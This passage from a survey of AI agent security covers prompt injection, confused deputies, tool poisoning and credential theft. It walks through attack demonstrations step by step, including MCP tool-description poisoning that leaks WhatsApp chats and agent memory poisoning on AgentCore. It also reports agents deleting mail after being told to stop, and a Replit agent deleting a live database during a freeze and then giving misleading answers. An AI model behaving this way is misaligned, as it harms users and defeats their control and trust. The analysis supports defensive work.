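A person misled by a chatbot might transfer their savings or take the wrong medicine, which could be far worse than losing some appointments. But an agent also gives answers, so it can mislead its user in the same ways. With the same model and the same text, the worst outcome of a single attack is therefore at least as bad for an agent as for a chatbot. This does not show that agents cause more harm in total, which also depends on how many people use each and how often attackers try.

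Chatbots have also leaked data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a July 2026 attack on Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat, which remembers past conversations and can open web pages. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude could visit, but allowed links found on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a website where Claude's choice of links revealed a user's name, home city and employer to him. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

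This case fits the argument because the product could access private information and had a tool that contacted outside servers. It belongs somewhere between the two columns of the table, although people call it a chatbot.

### Human assistants

A human assistant who answers the same mail also has the employer's authority, reads strangers' messages and sometimes believes them. In business email compromise, criminals use email to trick staff into sending them money or information, often by posing as a supplier or manager. This fraud cost $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

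Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "fraud"* includes a November 2026 post about refund fraud at luxury hotels. Attackers used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox, copied genuine refund requests and got fraudulent ones approved. The post criticises the usual advice not to click on links, which cannot work for staff whose job is to answer emails from strangers. A personal agent that handles mail also has to answer emails from strangers.

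In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan nevertheless argue that people are harder to deceive than AI. Their example is a customer who tells a fast-food worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker knows what customers normally ask for, has been trained in procedures, can consult a manager, and tends to pause when something feels wrong. They accept that these defences sometimes fail, citing a man who phoned restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees.

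They concluded in January 2026 that LLMs were far more gullible than people. Anthropic's later results make that less certain, at least for its own products, because its automated check caught many more of the dangerous commands than human testers did. But those testers were approving a program's commands, not judging whether a supplier's email was genuine. A fair comparison would give human assistants and agents the same inbox and the same fraudulent messages, and neither source did this.

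Scale is a clearer difference between agents and human assistants. A trick that works on one human assistant may fail on the next, who has different habits and a different employer. But millions of people may use agents that run on the same model, so a message that works against one agent has a good chance of working against many others.

### Hardy's compiler

The term confused deputy, which David C applies to LLMs, comes from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Users could tell the compiler to write debugging information to a file of their choice. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

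The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, and the billing records were lost.

Norm Hardy found no obvious mistake in the compiler's code. The code was correct when written and became unsafe only when Tymshare granted the extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. He traced the failure to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler used the user's authority to write debugging output and its own to write statistics, but it could not specify which to use for a given file.

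Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a reference to the output file instead of its name. A user who has no permission to write to the billing file has no such reference to pass.

A personal agent has a related problem. Hardy's compiler took its request from one person and had authority from two sources. A personal agent gets all its authority from its owner, but text from many people can influence its actions. Letting the agent choose which authority to use would not help, because it would use the same mail token whether it was acting on the owner's request or a stranger's email.

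Ordinary software, like an agent, holds its user's authority. A mail program can delete every message in an account, and Hardy notes that any program a user runs receives that user's authority. This makes possible the Trojan horse, a program that looks useful but secretly does harm. In a legitimate mail program, however, the developer decides in advance which functions run, and the words in a message do not normally change that. If a message can trigger a deletion, the developer can find the fault and repair it. An agent's model is designed to choose actions partly on the basis of what it reads, so outside text can influence what the agent does even when the software has no such fault.

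Macros, the small programs inside office documents, have had the same weakness. They let a stranger's file act with the authority of whoever opened it, and criminals used them for years to spread malware.

### Two meanings of confused deputy

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal condition for a confused deputy. A privilege is a pair (o, r), meaning permission to perform operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

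1. U does not have the privilege (o, r).
2. D has the privilege (o, r).
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

In Hardy's case, D is the compiler, o is writing, and r is the billing file.

Recent papers on agents use the term for two different situations. Siu and colleagues use it when a logged-in user lacks a permission that the agent has. In their example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent answers, the employee gets the data through the agent's permissions. Siu and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection as a separate kind of attack.

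Papers from 2026 on delegation use the term for cases where an outsider steers an agent that has every permission it needs. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) summarises this as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues describe it similarly and add that the hostile request is hidden in a document, an email or a tool's response.

| | Siu and colleagues | Dantuluri and Sundi; Surapani and colleagues |
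|---|---|---|
| Who causes the action | A logged-in user | Someone whose text the agent reads |
| Who lacks the permission | That user | The outsider |
| Example | An employee obtains colleagues' salaries | The sender of an email gets the agent to forward private mail |
| Would limiting the agent to its user's permissions prevent it? | Yes | No, because the user may forward the mail |

The outsider version fits a personal agent better. The owner can already read the mail, change the calendar and spend the money, so the owner gains no new power by asking the agent to do it. Restricting the agent to the owner's permissions changes nothing, because those are the permissions it already has. The salary version applies when several people share an agent, for example when everyone in a family or team can message an agent connected to one person's accounts.

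Gallo's condition can cover both the salary case, where U is the employee, and the forwarding case, where U is the sender of the email. The sender cannot send mail from the owner's account but causes the agent to do so. This stretches the definition a little, since Gallo has in mind people and programs with an established identity, and the sender may be anonymous.

This reading of the condition also covers actions that the user wanted. In the dentist example, the receptionist had no permission to write to the calendar but the agent did, and the agent created an entry because the receptionist sent an email offering a time. All four parts of the condition hold, even though the user had asked the agent to add any appointments it found. For personal agents, the definition needs a fifth part, that the user did not authorise the agent to take the action at the outsider's request. Dantuluri and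 Sundi's phrase about unintended use includes that idea, but as with the payment card on the recipe page, there is no record to check it against.

### From reading an inbox to making a payment

Surapani and colleagues use an invented example to show how an agent can exceed its user's instructions while every credential remains valid. In the example, an agent called an orchestrator divides up the work, and a sub-agent handles one part of it.

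1. The user authorises the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. This task only requires reading.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text from an outsider.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent but does not pass on the limit to reading.
5. The sub-agent calls a payment tool, which receives a valid credential and carries out the payment.
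6. The payment service confirms the identity of the caller. It has no information about the email or the user's original request, so it cannot tell that the payment exceeds what the user authorised.

The payment goes through because of two separate failures. The orchestrator's model treats the outsider's text as part of its task, which is a prompt injection. The system then drops the read-only limit when the orchestrator delegates to the finance sub-agent, which is a fault in how it passes on authority. If the sub-agent had received only read permission, the service would have refused the payment even though the injection had succeeded.

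Gallo's notation makes the second fault precise. Let C₀ be the set of privileges that the user grants at the start, and let Cᵢ be the set that is available at step i. Gallo requires every later set to lie within the one before it:

**Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ**

Authority can then shrink but never grow as agents hand over work. In the invoice example, C₀ contains only permission to read the inbox, so a system that enforced this rule would block the payment. But the service in the example checks only whether the caller's credential allows payments.

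Dantuluri and Sundi looked for this kind of fault in common software for building agents. They ran an attack scenario on LangGraph, using a script in place of the model, and inspected the code of two similar frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. With default settings, none of the three restricted a hijacked agent to its assigned task. The MCP specification offered partial protection by tying each token to one server, but it did not require permissions to narrow when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product meant to address this problem. They acknowledge that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and that developers can add restrictions themselves.

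The same outcome is possible with a single agent. If its owner has connected both an inbox and a payment service, the agent holds both permissions during every task, even one that only requires reading. C₀ then includes a payment permission that the reading task doesn't need, and Gallo's rule would allow the payment because the agent had that permission from the start.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test of whether an agent's abilities allow an outsider to steal data. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. It can then read a hostile message, collect private information and send it to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft cannot happen.

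An ordinary email connection can supply all three, since the inbox contains both private mail and messages from strangers, and the agent can send replies. Each permission may look reasonable by itself. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes the same point about an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email. The agent can leak the documents without exceeding either permission, and a system that checks each action separately will not detect the leak.

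An agent can leak data through actions that seem safe, such as emailing its own user. In May 2026 Willison described a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send such emails without asking for approval. The emails could include images from outside servers, and when the user opened an email, the request for its image could carry private data to an attacker.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An outsider who wants to destroy something or take money may not need to learn anything about the user. All the harms below require exposure to untrusted content, but their other requirements differ.

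| Harm | Access to private data | A way to send data out | Power to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's note goes to an outsider | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The agent deletes Thursday's appointments | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| The agent pays a false invoice | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| The summary contains a false statement | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

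An agent that cannot contact the attacker may therefore pass Willison's test and still delete the user's calendar. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to cover such cases. It broadens access to private data to include "sensitive systems or private data", and broadens sending data out to the ability to "change state or communicate externally". Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

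Neither test covers false statements. Meta considers misinformation in an agent's answer a lower-consequence outcome and leaves it out of the rule. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, restricts ChatGPT's outbound connections, but OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer when the setting is on.

Both tests assume that the user or developer can take away some of the agent's authority, and doing so is the most practical reply to the argument from authority. Muruaga observes that an agent with no external communication tool cannot send documents out, whatever anyone writes in its context. An agent that can only read a calendar cannot delete appointments from it. This is consistent with the argument, since the possible harm shrinks with the permissions, and an agent with none is in the same position as the chatbot in the earlier table.

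Removing authority also makes an agent less useful. Meta gives the example of an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. To comply with the rule, it could process only mail from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first option stops it from dealing with new clients, and the second stops it from searching the inbox. The third keeps most of its functions but sometimes depends on a person reading drafts carefully, and Meta warns that users may confirm warnings without reading them. Meta also concedes that some popular uses do not fit the rule easily, such as agents that run in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

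## Tool misuse: permitted functions used for harmful ends

Tool misuse occurs when an agent uses a tool for an end the user did not request or had forbidden, even though the tool works as its developer intended and the agent has permission to call it. For example, a mail tool that sends the user's replies can also send a colleague's private note to a stranger. According to Wang and colleagues, the danger arises when the agent uses a tool in an unsafe context, with more privilege than the task needs, or as one step in a harmful sequence.

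### What counts as misuse

Other failures can look the same to the user. Suppose someone asks an agent to order groceries, and the groceries go to the wrong address.

| What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Hidden text on a recipe page led the agent to enter a stranger's address | Tool misuse |
| The agent entered the right address, but someone had altered the shop tool to redirect orders | Malicious tool |
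| The agent entered the right address, but a bug in the shop tool mixed up two customers | Software flaw |
| The agent typed house number 41 instead of 14 | Plain mistake |

Siu and colleagues describe a similar malicious tool, a tampered ordering function that sends the goods to an attacker and returns a false confirmation. The agent's call is correct, so a check on the call would find nothing wrong. With the mistyped house number, the call is wrong but the agent is still trying to do what the user wanted. Tool misuse differs from both cases because the agent does something the user did not want.

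*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) uses the term "tool misuse" differently. It tested whether people could get customised versions of ChatGPT to use their built-in tools in ways that break OpenAI's usage rules, for example by generating a violent image. Here the user is the attacker, so the attacks are closer to jailbreaking.

Prompt injection can cause tool misuse, but each can occur without the other. Hidden text in a newsletter might lead an agent to write in its summary that a company is about to go bankrupt. This is injection without tool misuse, because the agent's only tool call was to read the mail, as the user had asked. If a user asks which of Thursday's meetings could be moved, and the agent moves them and notifies everyone invited, that is tool misuse without injection, because nobody planted an instruction.

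### Forms of misuse

In the simplest form of tool misuse, the agent chooses the wrong tool. For example, a user might ask it to put a draft where a colleague can find it, and the agent might make the draft public by using its web publishing tool instead of its shared folder tool.

The agent can also call the right tool with harmful arguments (the values it fills in, such as a recipient or an amount). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-language requests to clean up old items. An attacker's text leads the agent to treat current records as old, and the tool deletes them. Requiring a record number for each deletion would leave less room for such reinterpretation.

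Surveys also list excessive privilege, such as permission to delete mail for an agent that only summarises it, although this makes misuse more harmful rather than causing it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) counts an event as tool misuse only if the agent stays within its granted privileges. It puts an agent's abuse of inherited privileges or another party's credentials in a separate category.

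A harmless call can become harmful when an agent repeats it. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* describes "loop amplification", OWASP's term for an agent repeating a call without limit. For example, an agent might retry a payment each time the confirmation is slow, making several payments when the user wanted only one.

Wang and colleagues' list for OpenClaw also includes searching the file system, sending data to outside services and leaking private information from the context. These categories describe what the misuse achieves, so they overlap with the others. An agent that searches a disk for tax returns and emails them to a stranger fits at least two.

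### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

Some misuse is not visible in any single call, as Muruaga's example of leaked documents showed. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads the user's medical record and another that sends messages. The agent needs both to answer questions about prescriptions and confirm appointments, so a safety check that examines each call separately must allow both kinds of call.

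Let r be the call that reads the record and s the call that sends a message, and let check(x) equal 1 if the check allows call x and 0 if it blocks it. Because the check ignores earlier calls, its result for the sequence is the product of the two separate results:

**check(r, then s) = check(r) × check(s) = 1 × 1 = 1**

If a hostile email leads the agent to read the record and send its contents to an outsider, the check allows both steps. The check could prevent the leak by always blocking one of the calls, but then the agent could no longer answer questions about prescriptions or confirm appointments.

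A stricter check could examine the text and recipient of each message. It would probably catch a medical record copied word for word, but it might miss one that the agent had summarised or compressed first. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that reads a sensitive file, compresses it and uploads it. A check applied only to the upload has no information about where the data came from.

If the check keeps a record of earlier calls, it can detect that the agent is sending a message after reading private data. But the user may have asked for that, perhaps by telling the agent to send a list of prescriptions to a new dentist. The authorised task and the theft consist of the same two calls in the same order, so the check also needs the user's request. It may need a long history of calls as well, since an agent with long-term memory can read private data in one session and send it in another.

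The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) cites research on an attack called STAC as evidence that harmless-looking tools can form dangerous chains. An agent can also leak data without a separate sending tool. In an example from OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), an agent retrieves sensitive data and includes it in an ordinary response, bypassing restrictions on the individual tools.

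### False tool descriptions

A model chooses tools largely by their descriptions, so whoever writes a description can influence the choice. In *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), the security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that exploit this.

An attacker can use a false description to get the agent to choose the attacker's tool over a more suitable one. Wang and colleagues cite the "hacked-weather" case, in which a skill's altered description and priority settings sent ordinary weather questions to an attacker's code. The agent's choice was reasonable given the description it had.

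A tool's description can also change how the agent uses other tools. The runtime puts all the descriptions into the same context, so a weather tool's description can include instructions about sending mail. If the agent follows them, it misuses a legitimate mail tool, possibly without calling the weather tool.

The security firm Trail of Bits uses the term "line jumping" for a related problem, in which a tool server can influence the model before the agent uses any of the server's tools. Its *Jumping the line* (2025) warns that security checks lose their effect if an attack can begin before they are in place. A check that starts with the first tool call cannot keep a false tool description out of the model's context. It may still catch the misuse later, but by then it has to evaluate a call to a tool the user trusts.

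### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week after introducing the term, Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) on an agent with two MCP servers, a trusted one for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and one controlled by the attacker. The attacker's server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved it, the server replaced the tool's description with one that changed how the agent sent WhatsApp messages.

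The next message the agent sent went to the attacker's number, along with the chat history the agent had already retrieved. The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. Isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the attack depended only on the text of the description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, since the message left through the user's own account in the normal way.

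The user had two chances to notice the attack. When the user approved the new tool, its description was still harmless, and the agent software did not notify users when a description changed. Later, a dialog asked the user to confirm the message. It showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of a contact's name, and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen chats were further along the same line, visible only by scrolling sideways. A careful user might have questioned the number, but a user could approve the message without seeing everything in it.

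In a second test, the attacker had no server and sent the user a WhatsApp message instead. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message, followed its instructions and leaked the user's contacts. Invariant Labs found this attack somewhat harder to carry out and had to adapt the message to the text around it. The company suggested that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of how developers train them.

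Both tests were cases of tool misuse, because the agent used WhatsApp's legitimate sending function for something the user had not authorised. Each attack combined two permitted calls, one to list chats and one to send a message. Invariant Labs, which sells security products for agents, did not report how often the attacks succeeded. The tests therefore show that the weakness existed in April 2025, but not how reliably an attack would work on a current agent.

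### Amazon Q

OWASP's example of tool misuse is an incident involving Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. People had installed its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). An outsider modified the extension to instruct the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, and Amazon distributed the modified version in an official release on 17 July 2025.

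The company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), traced the intrusion to an access token with too broad a scope. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used the token to put malicious code into the extension's public code base, and the next release included it automatically. A syntax error prevented the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that the code was deliberately defective, as a warning about Amazon's security. Both accounts may be true, since the intruder could have made the syntax error on purpose.

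The plan fits the definition of tool misuse because the assistant would have used legitimate functions for managing files and cloud services to destroy things its users wanted to keep. But the code did not run, so the assistant did not misuse any tools. An intruder did abuse a credential, and Amazon did distribute tampered software, which OWASP classifies as a supply chain compromise.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) nevertheless cites Amazon Q as a case in which agents "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs". AWS's account contradicts this. The incident is better described as attempted tool misuse through a compromised release. The WhatsApp demonstration is a clearer example because the agent carried out the unauthorised action, although this happened in a test.

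### The deleted mail

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting mail from her real inbox, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. She had used the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. The agent kept deleting messages after she told it to stop, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune.

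Yue said that her real inbox, which was much larger than the test inbox, had triggered compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation becomes too long, the runtime replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue said that the summary had left out her instruction to ask first. The agent still had permission to delete mail.

The evidence comes mainly from Yue's own posts. She was not sure of the full cause, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Before the incident, she had removed every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

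Wang and colleagues call this kind of failure "instruction amnesia" and give the example of a summary that omits an instruction not to delete any emails. The failure can affect any agent that relies on a summary to preserve its user's restrictions. Yue didn't see the problem in weeks of testing because, she said, the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

### Other misuse without an attacker

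An agent can also overstep its task against the user's explicit instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software development platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. Kumar and colleagues note that the user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Sotiropoulos attributes the deletion to a maintenance task the agent had invented, and adds that the agent then gave misleading answers about what it had done.

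Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 487 publicly reported events involving AI agents and similar systems from 2022 to September 2026. Its tables include 81 events in which a generative AI system acted and someone suffered real harm. Of these, 34 involved no adversary, 44 came from attacks or attempted attacks outside research, and three came from research or from privately reported weaknesses.

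Not all 34 were tool misuse, but the failures without an adversary include destructive commands and posts nobody requested. The registry depends on what people choose to publish, so its figures cannot show how often agents fail or whether attacks are more common than accidents. They do show that a substantial share of the harm reported so far involved no attacker.

### Whether misuse requires an attacker

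OWASP's documents differ on whether tool misuse requires an attacker. Its *Agentic AI* defines tool misuse as the result of attackers manipulating an agent. But the entry in its Top 10 for agents, also from December 2025, has a longer list of causes, which Galileo gives as prompt injection, misalignment (an agent pursuing aims that differ from its user's), unsafe delegation and ambiguous instructions. The summaries in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also mention ambiguity. Two Microsoft employees served on the list's review board.

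The examples add to the confusion. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the Replit deletion in a separate class, "rogue agents", even though the agent used permitted functions to destroy data. They chose Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse, although no tool ran in that case. Wang and colleagues also treat a lost instruction as a cause of rogue agents, and use "tool misuse" only for cases where something induces the agent to act harmfully.

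*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a rule for identifying tool misuse in an agent's records. A call counts as misuse if it could cause serious harm, its effects go beyond the task, and untrusted content or abnormal feedback influenced it. Yue's case meets the first two conditions but probably not the third. An auditor could trace the deletion through the records and find no hostile text, because the loss of an instruction caused it.

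Other researchers define tool misuse without requiring an attacker. Kumar and colleagues require only that the agent use a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges, and they record separately whether anyone attacked it. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) class tool-calling failures as threats that arise from an agent's interaction with its surroundings, separate from those that outside adversaries start. In their account, confusing instructions with data can make these failures worse but is not their main cause.

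If cases are classed by what the agent did, the deleted mail belongs with the WhatsApp demonstration, because in both the agent used a legitimate function for something its user had not authorised. Meetings that an agent moves without being asked belong there too, although a vaguer request, such as "sort out Thursday", would make it harder to say what the user had authorised. A mistyped house number is still only a mistake, because the agent was trying to deliver the groceries to the user.

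It is still useful to record the cause separately, because an attacker can choose the target and repeat an attack that works, whereas the harm from a lost instruction isn't directed towards anyone's goal. The two causes also need different tests. Kumar and colleagues point out that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of tests for agents, begin with an attacker's instruction, so none could reproduce what happened to Yue. Removing the agent's permission to delete mail would protect against both causes, but a filter for hostile instructions would have found none in Yue's case.

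## Credential theft and credential abuse

An attacker who steals a credential no longer has to deceive the agent, and switching the agent off does not stop them. In the WhatsApp demonstration, by contrast, the attacker had to use the user's own agent to send out the stolen chats.

Credential abuse is the use of a credential for an unauthorised purpose. A thief can abuse a stolen copy, and an agent can abuse a credential that never leaves the credential store. For example, if a hostile email leads an agent to forward a colleague's note to the attacker, the runtime attaches the mail token to the call as usual, and the attacker receives the note without ever obtaining the token.

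People and agents also disclose credentials by accident, with no attacker involved. For example, a programmer might publish a project folder without knowing that an agent saved a password in it. Anyone who finds the password can then use it.

| | Theft | Abuse through the agent | Accidental disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the credential goes | To the attacker | Nowhere: the agent uses it for the attacker | To a place where outsiders may find it |
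| How long the attacker's access lasts | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it | As long as hostile text influences the agent, often one session | No access until someone finds the credential, then the same as for theft |
| What the service's logs show | Valid requests, perhaps from an unfamiliar device or place | Valid requests from the user's own agent | Nothing unusual until someone uses the credential |
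| What ends it | Revoking the credential | Removing the hostile text or the agent's permission | Revoking the credential, since copies may survive deletion |

Credential theft and credential abuse need different remedies. Replacing a stolen token locks the thief out. But if the cause is a poisoned note in the agent's memory, the agent will receive the new token and may follow the note again. Clearing the memory removes the note but does not stop a thief who has a copy of the token.

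### Why a stolen token can outlive the session

An agent's session exists only in its runtime, not at the mail provider, so closing the chat or even uninstalling the agent does not necessarily invalidate a token.

Suppose the provider issues an access token at 9:00 that is valid for an hour, and an attacker copies it at 9:10. The agent finishes its task at 9:15. At 9:40 the user notices a strange message in the sent folder and revokes the token. The attacker's access lasts from the copying until expiry or revocation, whichever comes first:

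**min(10:00, 9:40) − 9:10 = 30 minutes**

How long the attacker has access does not depend on when the agent's session ends. If the attacker also copied the refresh token, access may continue past 10:00, until the provider stops accepting that token too. Some services check only a token's expiry time, not whether it has been revoked, so the attacker would have access to them until 10:00 whatever the user did at 9:40.

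Revoking the token stops further requests but does not undo what the attacker has already done. In half an hour, the attacker could copy much of the mailbox, email the user's contacts and set up a rule that forwards new mail to an outside address. After revocation, the attacker still has the copies, and the mail service keeps forwarding new mail because the rule does not need the token. The user has to find and undo each change separately.

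Owners often take much longer than half an hour to respond. The median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public code repository is 94 days, according to Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, as cited by Sonar, which makes code-checking software. NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on credentials used by software, warns that after a coding agent exposes a secret, further copies may remain in prompts, logs and files the agent produced. It advises replacing the credential immediately.

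### Secrets in the context and in local files

Once a secret is in the model's context, the model can repeat it in an answer, a file or a tool call. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the secret is also sent there.

Other programs running under the user's account can usually read the files where an agent keeps its credentials, so malware may be able to copy a token without deceiving the model.

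A browser agent can open any site where the user is logged in, so it can reach secrets that are neither on the user's disk nor in the chat. In June 2026, the browser security company LayerX demonstrated this on six AI browsers and browser extensions, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how a malicious web page presented the agent with a game that rewarded wrong answers, then directed it to the victim's work repository on GitHub. There the agent copied login credentials for another system and passed them to the attacker. All six agents did this, and none flagged it as a violation of its rules.

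The attack combined credential abuse and credential theft. The agent used the victim's logged-in session to open the repository, but the session cookie stayed in the browser. The credentials the agent found in the repository went to the attacker, who could have used them without the agent.

LayerX used a harmless text file, so nobody lost anything. The test shows that the attack could work on all six products, but not how often it would succeed. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies did not reply.

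### Control interfaces open to the internet

Owners manage their OpenClaw agent through a control interface. If an owner leaves this interface open to the internet without adequate protection, a stranger may be able to use it too.

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw security reports from early 2026. In a case dated 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control interfaces. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the agent's configuration file. The researcher could also send the agent chat messages to use its skills and gain full administrative control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

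An attacker could read the configuration file without prompt injection, so even a model that ignored every hostile instruction would not have protected the credentials in it. A researcher found the interfaces on the public internet, so the case is evidence that credentials were exposed, but not that criminals stole them.

Two of the other cases began with a web page. A flaw dated 1 February let an attacker take over the computer running OpenClaw and turn off the agent's requests for confirmation after the user clicked one link. On 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an indirect prompt injection that planted lasting instructions in the agent. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server. An attacker who abuses credentials in this way can keep access after the session ends without copying the credentials.

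MITRE distinguishes techniques that researchers have "demonstrated" from those "realized" in actual attacks. In February 2026 it rated harvesting credentials through an agent's tools as demonstrated and exfiltrating data through those tools as realized. The ratings cover each technique's use against any system, so "realized" does not mean that criminals had used the technique against OpenClaw's users.

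### Over-broad cloud roles

An agent that runs in the cloud usually has a role, which is a set of permissions that the cloud provider gives the agent. The provider issues temporary credentials for the role, so the damage from stolen credentials depends on what the role allows.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that AgentCore's starter toolkit created roles with privileges across a customer's whole AWS account. An attacker who compromised one agent could then use it to compromise the customer's other AgentCore agents.

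The security company Zenity published a related chain of attacks on 8 October 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, it worked as follows:

1. The researchers built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own temporary credentials from an internal service and send them to an outside server, which it did.
2. The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer.
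3. The default role covered all AgentCore resources in the same account and region. The researchers could download other agents' code, read users' private conversations and retrieve stored API keys and OAuth secrets.
4. They wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory that made those agents fetch instructions from an address under the researchers' control before every answer.

The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the memory entries remained, so expiry alone would not have ended the attacker's influence over the other agents.

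The attack relied on the first agent following instructions to send out its credentials, and on other agents following instructions in the planted memory entries. But the researchers could reach those other agents only because the role's permissions covered them. A role limited to one agent would have confined the damage to that agent.

Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS made the internal service harder to exploit in newly deployed agents. The role was unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September AWS had removed the role's permission to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve secrets from the main store.

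AWS said this was not a vulnerability but "expected and documented" behaviour. The dispute is partly about whether Amazon or the developer should narrow the role's permissions. Developers who kept the default settings were equally exposed whoever was responsible. Zenity attacked its own agent, so its work shows what those settings allowed but doesn't show that criminals exploited them.

AgentCore is a platform for developers, not a personal agent, but a company that ran many users' personal agents under one broad role would create the same problem. Credentials stolen through one user's agent could give access to other users' data.

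### Installed skills and MalTool's taxonomy

A user who installs a skill may be giving a stranger's code access to the agent's files. In *MalTool* (February 2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues explain that an installed tool usually cannot see the user's request unless the agent passes it on, but it inherits the agent's access to the file system, including stored credentials. They classify 13 things a malicious tool might do by the security property each violates: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Availability means that a system works when its user needs it.

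| Property | Malicious behaviour |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the user's prompt and the record of the agent's actions to an attacker |
| | Saving that information in a local file for later transfer |
| | Sending out files that contain memory, reference documents or credentials |
| | Credential harvesting |
| | Credential abuse |
| Integrity | Adding false records to the agent's memory or reference documents |
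| | Deleting local files |
| | Deleting database records |
| | Downloading malicious programs |
| Availability | Taking over the computer's main processor |
| | Taking over its graphics processor |
| | Slowing the tool's responses |
| | Encrypting files |

Hu and colleagues define credential harvesting as searching for passwords, API keys and similar secrets in a local settings file. Credential abuse means using the harvested secrets to make unauthorised requests to outside services. For example, a tool could make enough calls with a stolen API key to use up the key owner's quota or leave the owner with a large bill.

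A tool can find a key without sending it to anyone, so harvesting in this sense is not yet theft. The taxonomy lists sending files to an attacker separately. Its definition of abuse covers only credentials that a malicious tool has harvested, so it excludes a mail token that an agent uses normally after reading a hostile email.

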